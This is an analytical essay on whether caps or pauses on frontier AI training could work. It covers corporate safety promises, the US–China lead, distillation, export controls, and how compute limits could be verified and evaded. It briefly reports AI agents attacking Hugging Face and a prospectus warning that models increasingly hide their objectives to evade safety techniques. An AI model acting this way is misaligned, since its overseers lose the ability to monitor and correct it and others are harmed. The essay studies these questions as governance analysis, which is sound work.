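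Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but he could also have made it in 2023. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. In the month it withdrew the promise, the company was worth $380 billion. Pausing had become much more expensive, and Anthropic was much closer to models that might have required it to pause.

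Companies held back in 2026 although no law required it. Amodei has said that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after safety tests. In November, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

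These delays show that companies don't always put profit first. But they are weak evidence about a lasting cap, because they were mostly short and each company could decide when to resume. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading, and that no outsider saw the original date for the postponed run. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

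In that prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Mowshowitz concludes from the document that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

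Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to abandon its safety measures. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its owners' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake appoints most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But these arrangements don't protect the company from competition for customers and capital, which was Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause.

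Amodei believes competition can also spread good practices. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. OpenAI did promise to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise. But Mowshowitz suspects some recruits praise a practice to show they will fit in. He also reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly because doing so would expose trade secrets. Rivals seem willing to copy safety practices as long as they cost little, but capping their best models would be very expensive.

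Commercial pressure has undermined safety in other industries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for DNA research, with the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

### What changes when a rule binds every rival

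If companies drop their promises because rivals might not keep similar ones, a law that binds all of them should help. Amodei argues that developers would not lose their commercial advantage if the pace of AI development were coordinated. The AI Futures Project sees a case for starting with US regulation, which would at least cover the leading American companies.

Suppose two companies face a cap. If one exceeds it and the other doesn't, the first gains $10 billion and the second loses $10 billion. If both exceed it, neither gains on the other. A company that expects its rival to cheat will want to cheat too, to avoid the loss. Even if it trusts its rival to comply, it could still gain $10 billion by cheating. A law therefore needs penalties as well as universal coverage, and the penalties also reassure each company that its rivals will comply.

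A company would probably earn less from a model it trained in secret than from one it could sell openly. Selling a model far better than the cap should allow would invite an investigation. The company could instead use the model only for its own research, or train a smaller, legal-looking model on its outputs, but either would bring in money more slowly.

Under a cap, companies could also earn money from the models they already have. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Modest savings on training could make it profitable again. OpenAI is further from breaking even. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the company's adjusted operating margin as −109%, so at its present revenue it would have to cut costs by more than half.

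Serving more customers would help, but a cap on training runs would free little compute for that. If final training runs use a tenth of research compute, the company in Larsen and Dean's example would free about 6% of its chips by stopping them, enough to serve a third more customers. A cap on research compute would free far more. Either way, the extra capacity may earn less than the existing capacity. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing capacity already fell in the third quarter.

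Profits might also shrink as cheaper rivals approached the cap, since the leaders could no longer stay ahead by training larger models. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use less of Claude as it develops more AI of its own. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is more than 18 times its annualized revenue, so investors are paying mainly for growth they expect later. A cap could erase hundreds of billions of dollars of that value even if every company obeyed it and made a profit. Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby to block the cap or have it repealed, since lobbying is legal and much safer than breaking the cap.

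### Would the leading companies write the rules for themselves?

Critics also worry that the leading companies would support a rule and shape it to their own advantage, a form of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to exempting a few powerful companies from antitrust law so they can agree on how fast AI should advance. Competitors who agree to slow their research save money, and customers get worse products.

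Another complaint, made by Tech Trenches, is that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while a newcomer would bear the same costs with a fraction of the money. Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that, as Politico reported in October, Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. The episode suggests that a company can sincerely want regulation and still ask for a weak version.

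Defenders of a cap can answer these charges better than defenders of testing and licensing can. A cap holds back only the largest developers, so it burdens newcomers little and gives them a chance to catch up. If a legislature sets the limit, the companies need no private agreement or antitrust exemption, and the largest of them have the most to lose.

But a cap below the size of existing models would protect the companies that own them from competition. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and one company already sells a model trained with 5 × 10^26. A newcomer couldn't legally train an equally capable model until training methods became five times as efficient. That would take about a year and a half if the compute needed falls 3x a year, or about seven months if it falls 16x a year, the rate MIRI measured for catching up. Legislators could prevent this by setting the cap no lower than the largest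 existing training run, which would shorten the delay the ban causes. They could also keep the lower cap and restrict the sale of models above it, but the companies selling those models would resist.

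## Would a ban in one country let another overtake it?

An American law could bind every American company and still leave Chinese companies free to train whatever their chips allow. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese companies that have not slowed will pull ahead.

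Amodei hopes that slowing down could leave "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But he says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, if only the US slowed down, it could gain a year at most, and that would use up its whole lead.

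### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between two countries by how long one country's models take to match a score the other's have already reached. If an American model first reaches a score in April and a Chinese model matches it in November, the gap is seven months. On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

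The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's best score. A government considering a ban needs to know the forward-looking gap but can only forecast it. The forecast depends on chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in August. The first American model to reach 155 came out a month earlier, but a straight line between the two American scores passes 155 in April, which makes the gap four months.

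Most of the recent estimates that give the gap in months are close to Epoch AI's. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. In tests on cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

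Other reports suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic on the LiveBench benchmark. These percentages don't convert into time, because good models' scores cluster near a test's maximum. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model scored 65.

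All these comparisons use public releases. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this.

### What chip export controls have shown

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are the nearest thing to a test of restricted compute, but they differ from a cap on training runs. A chip shortage limits experiments as well as large runs, without setting a legal maximum for any single run. Chinese companies can also learn from American companies that face no such shortage, which would not be possible if a cap applied to everyone.

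The controls seem to work best on chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that worries about risks from advanced AI, the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because China can't buy the best chipmaking machines or enough fast memory. But Chinese companies still get American chips by buying permitted models (more than a million graphics cards this year), smuggling others, and renting the best ones in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so they could train a model on about 300 rented servers.

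This leakage makes the controls a poor test of what a well-enforced limit would do. There is some evidence that enforcement matters. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

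#### DeepSeek-V3

People who think the export controls failed usually point to DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, about eleven times as many. Meta trained Llama on H100 chips, and DeepSeek used H800s, a version Nvidia made for China under earlier export rules, with slower connections between chips.

Epoch AI also estimates training compute for many of the models on its index, and these estimates suggest that DeepSeek was not an outlier.

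| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 3 (US) | early 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet their scores are so close that the difference could be noise. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both Chinese models. This is good evidence that a developer with modest training runs can stay within several months of the frontier while others push it forward.

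DeepSeek's run is much weaker evidence that the company could have reached that level alone, or cheaply. The 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the final run. Calero uses an estimate for another company in which final runs take about a tenth of research compute. If the same share applied to DeepSeek, its research would have needed about 28 million chip-hours in all. The H800 was still an advanced chip, so the run is little evidence of what a company could do without one. DeepSeek also built on published Western work, starting with the transformer, and could study the outputs of American models.

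In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (February 2025), Amodei argues that DeepSeek's saving mostly followed an existing trend, which he puts at about 4x a year. At that rate, the trend explains less than a twofold saving over the five months between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The rest of the elevenfold difference must come from DeepSeek's own methods, or from Llama being unusually inefficient to train for its quality.

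### Following is easier than leading

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese companies were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The estimate builds on one from the Institute for Progress. American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, and past trends suggest that this should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

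In written testimony to a US Senate committee in April, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had done this copying through more than 16 million exchanges with its models, using over 24,000 accounts. Anthropic later accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of 151 million such exchanges.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Besides using distillation, a company that trails by a few months can adopt methods others have shown to work, buy training data and reinforcement learning environments after their prices have fallen, and pick up ideas from blog posts, parties or spies. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's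 first, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI still doubts that followers can close the whole gap this way.

If Chinese companies depend on American progress, an American slowdown would slow them too. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies keep building models but release them six months later, so Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap, counting unreleased models, would stay about the same or even widen. In the second, a rule limits American companies' research compute or their use of AI for research. ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Giving up a large share of compute would therefore set them back relatively few steps.

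The Institute's figures allow a rough check. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, and the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months. On this basis, the table shows the lead that would eventually result from a cut by half and from Larsen and Dean's 15% cap if China did not slow down.

| American research compute | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
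|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Cut from 64% to 15% | 6.2 months | 3.1 months | none |

The last two columns differ only in their assumption about how copying works, and that assumption determines whether the US keeps a lead under a strict cap. ChinaTalk's reasoning supports the first of the two, because a company close behind the leader has less left to copy, but nobody has measured this.

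ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and it comes mainly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. American companies are trying to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect programming skills, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. If the measures succeed, the US would have a larger lead and so more room to slow down, but Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

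A long halt by one country would still let a close rival overtake it. If American companies stopped improving their models for two years, Chinese companies that are seven months behind would reach the American level in seven months at their normal pace, or in 14 months at half that pace.

A cap on the size of training runs would shrink the American lead less than a halt would, because American companies could keep improving their methods and would still have more chips for experiments than Chinese companies. If Chinese runs started at the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's and grew 5x a year, they would pass an American cap of 10^26 FLOP in about two years, but a cap of 10^25 in only about six months. Chinese runs may have grown a good deal since 2025, which would shorten both periods.

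### Is the American lead in chips large enough?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Avi Parrack argues that compute is a better measure of the US advantage over China than its few months' lead in research. The US has about nine times as much compute as China, which would need years to catch up. He estimates that a leading US company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. By his estimates, the US company could give up part of its lead to work on safety and still match Chinese research using a fraction of its chips.

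The remaining chips could run AI systems in the economy and, if necessary, the military. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Parrack adds that a slower pace might avoid setbacks like OpenAI's forced pauses in 2026, and would give companies time to secure their models. If a foreign government stole those models, the US could quickly lose most of its lead.

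Estimates of the US's compute advantage over China vary with what people count. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US, roughly seven times China's share of about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian argues that power can't make up for missing chips and memory.

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. In an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, a single Chinese project had 10% of the world's compute and a leading American company had 15 to 20%. The American company would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, and Parrack's large national ratio would be a poor guide to the race between them.

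Another objection is that export controls might fail. This danger seems serious because 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. The nine-to-one ratio depends heavily on policy, and a government could change it during a slowdown of several years.

The US might also lose its lead by accident. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so American officials might not learn that a Chinese company had caught up until it released a much better model. They could guard against this by keeping several months of the lead in reserve, but that would shorten the slowdown.

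### Does every month count?

Sacks thinks that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". He has a point if AI systems soon do most AI research, since a small lead could then grow. Parrack would answer that a country with far more chips can regain lost ground quickly once research depends on AI labour.

80,000 Hours notes that Sacks also pushed for looser restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was in government, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month counts. But the argument may be right even if he applied it inconsistently.

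Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, but none of those she asked could say how many months ahead would be enough. Without a specific number, a government can always postpone limits until it is further ahead.

Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He and his colleagues think making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. They want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei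 also wants coordination with China, but without a pause and with the export controls still in place.

Beijing has so far reacted coolly. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, experts describe the American proposals as an attempt to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, expects no company to really slow down, because each wants only the others to. Yet China's non-binding official guidance now lists AI that improves itself or deceives its evaluators among the risks, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks China takes the danger seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The American and Chinese governments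 agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI.

An agreement to cap training runs equally in the US and China would hold back the leaders first, so China has more reason to accept one than the US does. If both countries agreed to cut their research compute by the same percentage, the American advantage would remain, so China would probably reject the agreement. Under either agreement, each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

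### Evidence that would decide between these views

The effort to block distillation is becoming a natural experiment in how much Chinese companies depend on American models. If the gap grows from about seven months towards 13 over the next year, they depended heavily on those models, and ChinaTalk is probably right that an American slowdown would have slowed them. If the gap stays the same even though the blocking works, they can advance largely on their own, and Amodei's limit applies in full. However, the US tightened its rules on chip rental at about the same time, so a wider gap could have either cause. Comparing companies might help to separate the two causes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, while Zhipu seems to have relied on rented American ones, so a rental ban should hurt Zhipu more.

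Researchers could also learn from periods when American companies hold back their models, if the companies tell them when each model was finished. If Chinese releases slow down a few months after American ones do, that would support ChinaTalk's account. For Parrack's argument, the most useful figures would be the compute of the largest Chinese project and how much additional chips speed up research, since national totals matter less if China pools its resources.

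The disagreement with Lifland is about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If a year of work on nearly dangerous models is enough, the US might manage alone by using up most of its lead. If it takes five years, the lead is too short by any plausible estimate, even one that assumes China can copy nothing.

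## Can a limit on training be verified and enforced?

Penalties and treaties work only if someone finds out when a company or country exceeds the limit. In April 2023, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, responded to the open letter that asked for a pause by arguing that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Nuclear inspectors can search for uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few uses, but data and computing power are easy to get and almost all their uses are legal. Villasenor thought the US government lacked the staff and technology to check, so it would have to let companies and universities certify their own compliance, and would have trouble even listing which ones to ask.

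Inspectors would have to find the computers and then establish what people were using them for. The computers used for the largest training runs have become much easier to find because those runs have grown so much since 2023.

### The largest sites are hard to hide

OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, according to William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The chips are at Stargate, a data centre in Texas that is larger than New York's Central Park. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Companies are planning even larger sites. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University,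 reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Nvidia had signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of computing, with the first gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, due in late 2026.

Satellites can photograph a data center large enough to train such a model, and its electricity use also reveals it. Fithian adds that the chips can be traced through manufacturers' sales records and the tax filings in which businesses deduct such purchases. Anyone breaking the limit would also have to pretend for months that the chips were being used for something else.

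Smaller sites are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, assesses how easily governments could find sites of different sizes. The table shows these assessments and how long each site would need for a forbidden training run, using the paper's assumption that H100 chips work at half their rated speed in a low-precision number format.

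| H100 chips at the site | Can governments find it? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

A developer trying to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP within four months would need a site that intelligence agencies could probably find. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only about 100 chips, so Villasenor's doubts largely hold for a cap that low. Enforcing a stricter cap therefore depends more on informers and on records of who owns each chip.

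### Few companies can make the chips

Chips are more like centrifuges than Villasenor allowed, at least in how hard they are to make. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

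AI chips are easier to count at some stages of production than at others. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of both the world's fast memory and its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video. Inspectors could therefore account for most new AI chips by tracking memory and packaging, without sorting them from the processors in phones.

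A country would also find it hard to build a secret supply of chips. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, new manufacturing capacity takes years to build even for companies limited only by demand. China has tried hardest to make everything at home. Fithian says the country can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

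Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, an industry newsletter, cites a New York Times forecast that the number of AI chips will grow from about 20 million now to some 200 million by the end of 2028. A census that missed 1% of today's chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for, roughly twice as many as Astra took. Most would probably be scattered among many owners and useless for a large run. But Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so a census that is 99% complete may not be good enough.

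### What are the chips doing?

Villasenor's other point, that computing power has endless legal uses, is harder to answer. A data centre that serves customers looks much the same from outside as one that trains a new model. The United Nations scientific advisers' brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists what a government might want to confirm, including the properties of a training run, the amount of compute and whether a developer carried out its safety tests.

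Inspectors could measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic, since training currently requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. They could also restrict those connections, so that the chips can serve customers but can't train efficiently. Or they could ask the operator for a record of every job, pick some at random and run them again to see whether the results match.

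Rerunning jobs works best against large violations. Suppose inspectors check 50 randomly chosen stretches of chip time, and a rerun always exposes a false record. If a secret training run takes up 10% of the site's chip time, they have a 99.5% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^50). If it takes up 1%, the chance is about 39%, and they would need around 300 checks to reach 95%.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses mechanisms in chips that might eventually prove how much compute a job used without revealing its data. No such mechanism can yet be trusted against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing one would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted from then, which gives a date between late 2027 and late 2030. Installing the mechanisms in existing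 chips would take additional time. Until the mechanisms are in place, inspectors have to be at the site, or the owner has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. An Executive Council would govern it, at first with only the United States and China as members, and a technical body would run the inspections. The treaty's numbers are the drafters' best guesses and would be open to negotiation.

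| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent | only at a declared site |

The limit covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which closes one of the gaps a cap on pretraining alone would leave. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public parameters that nobody can withdraw, but governments could still stop people from improving them much.

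In the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP needed for the run. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the upper limit.

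#### From factory to data centre

Within 120 days, each country would find all its larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to do anything. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Companies with small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments would submit a register of chips with serial numbers, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had watched someone destroy it.

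Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, because a country could use it to build up its own supply of chips and then leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy either.

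#### Research and inspections

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips, because better methods would otherwise steadily weaken the compute limits. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. That group is small enough to track, but the draft concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

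Countries would use their own intelligence services to look for violations, and would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If there was credible evidence of a secret site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still rely on satellites and spies, but the two governments most able to cheat would face the weakest inspections.

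#### When someone breaks the rules

Each government would punish companies and researchers under its own laws. In the United States, that would require new legislation. Villasenor wrote in 2023 that no federal or state agency had clear authority to stop people from training large models, and that any moratorium would immediately face a court challenge, partly over whether the constitutional right to receive information includes using it to train a model.

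The draft relies on diplomatic pressure and sanctions against governments, followed if necessary by action to disrupt the forbidden project. Barnett says this could mean military force in extreme cases, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. Without a credible threat, the treaty could do little to stop a country that breaks it openly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could complete a training run a hundred times over the limit in 12 days, long before sanctions had any effect.

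Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If the world destroyed its AI chips and stopped making them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. They therefore proposed a treaty that would keep the chips and monitor them. In November 2025, they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so.

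### Replacing the chips that can train

In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which would remove the chips that make a sudden violation possible while keeping AI services running. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Owners would retire the older chips as the new ones became available.

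A chip can be good at running a model and nearly useless for training one. Training has to change the model's parameters, while running it only reads them. Designers can leave out or restrict the operations that only training needs. They can also build one approved model's parameters permanently into the circuits, so the chip can run no other model. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. If nobody could train new frontier models, the chips would stay useful for longer.

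A hardwired pause would make inspectors' work simpler. They would check the chip design at the factory, whereas MIRI's treaty requires them to keep checking what general-purpose chips are doing for as long as the treaty lasts. A government that later expelled the inspectors would be left with chips that can't train AI models. During the changeover, though, inspectors would still have to find and monitor the old chips, so the plan starts with the same count of existing chips and immature verification tools as MIRI's.

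#### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. All three belong to the group behind the working paper. Mint carries their article in English.

The condition about efficiency is demanding. Suppose reproducing Astra takes 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can reliably find any group of 10,000 or more. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a group too small for them to find reliably could reproduce Astra after about two years. For inspectors to still reliably detect an attempt after ten years, efficiency could improve by only about 26% a year (1.26^10 is about 10), or about 58% a year if they could find groups of 1,000.

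These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because the old chips would be wearing out and a cheat would have trouble collecting even a few thousand that worked. The pause would also slow research into better methods, since researchers need training chips to test their ideas. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest allowing some of these chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work openly. But for a ten-year pause to hold, progress would have to fall well below its historical rate, and there's no evidence yet that stopping chip production alone would slow it that much, so a pause of a few years seems much better supported.

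The other obstacles are mainly political. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify the other's compliance. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part, though he thinks it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks got worse. Fithian thinks that if one of the two countries openly refused, other countries could slow it down a lot by cutting off supplies but couldn't easily stop it. Mint adds that leaders may lack the patience to cooperate for years, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them.

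### Will governments still be able to do this later?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett assesses which developments could remove the option of restraint and how hard each would be to undo.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Better training methods reduce the compute needed | almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | almost impossible |
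| AI chips spread too widely to track | difficult |
| Chip production spreads to more countries and companies | difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | yes |
| Governments refuse inspection or won't punish violations | yes |

A census of chips would have to become much more complete as training methods improve and chips spread. Barnett gives a rate only for training methods, which improve 3x to 60x a year. The forecast that Chip Briefing cites has the number of chips doubling roughly every nine months. Reproducing Astra takes about one in 200 of the world's AI chips today. If methods improve 3x a year, in two years it would take about 11,000 chips out of roughly 127 million, or one in 11,000. Inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip to be sure that nobody had that many. Newer chips are also faster, so the real number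 would be smaller still.

Once a dangerous model existed, a cap on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters, because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. No developer could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, since developers routinely make many copies during training and the parameters of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

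Scher and colleagues did not restrict inference on existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI credits AI systems with a small part of its recent gains in pretraining. Both MIRI works also identify training spread over many small sites as a weak point.

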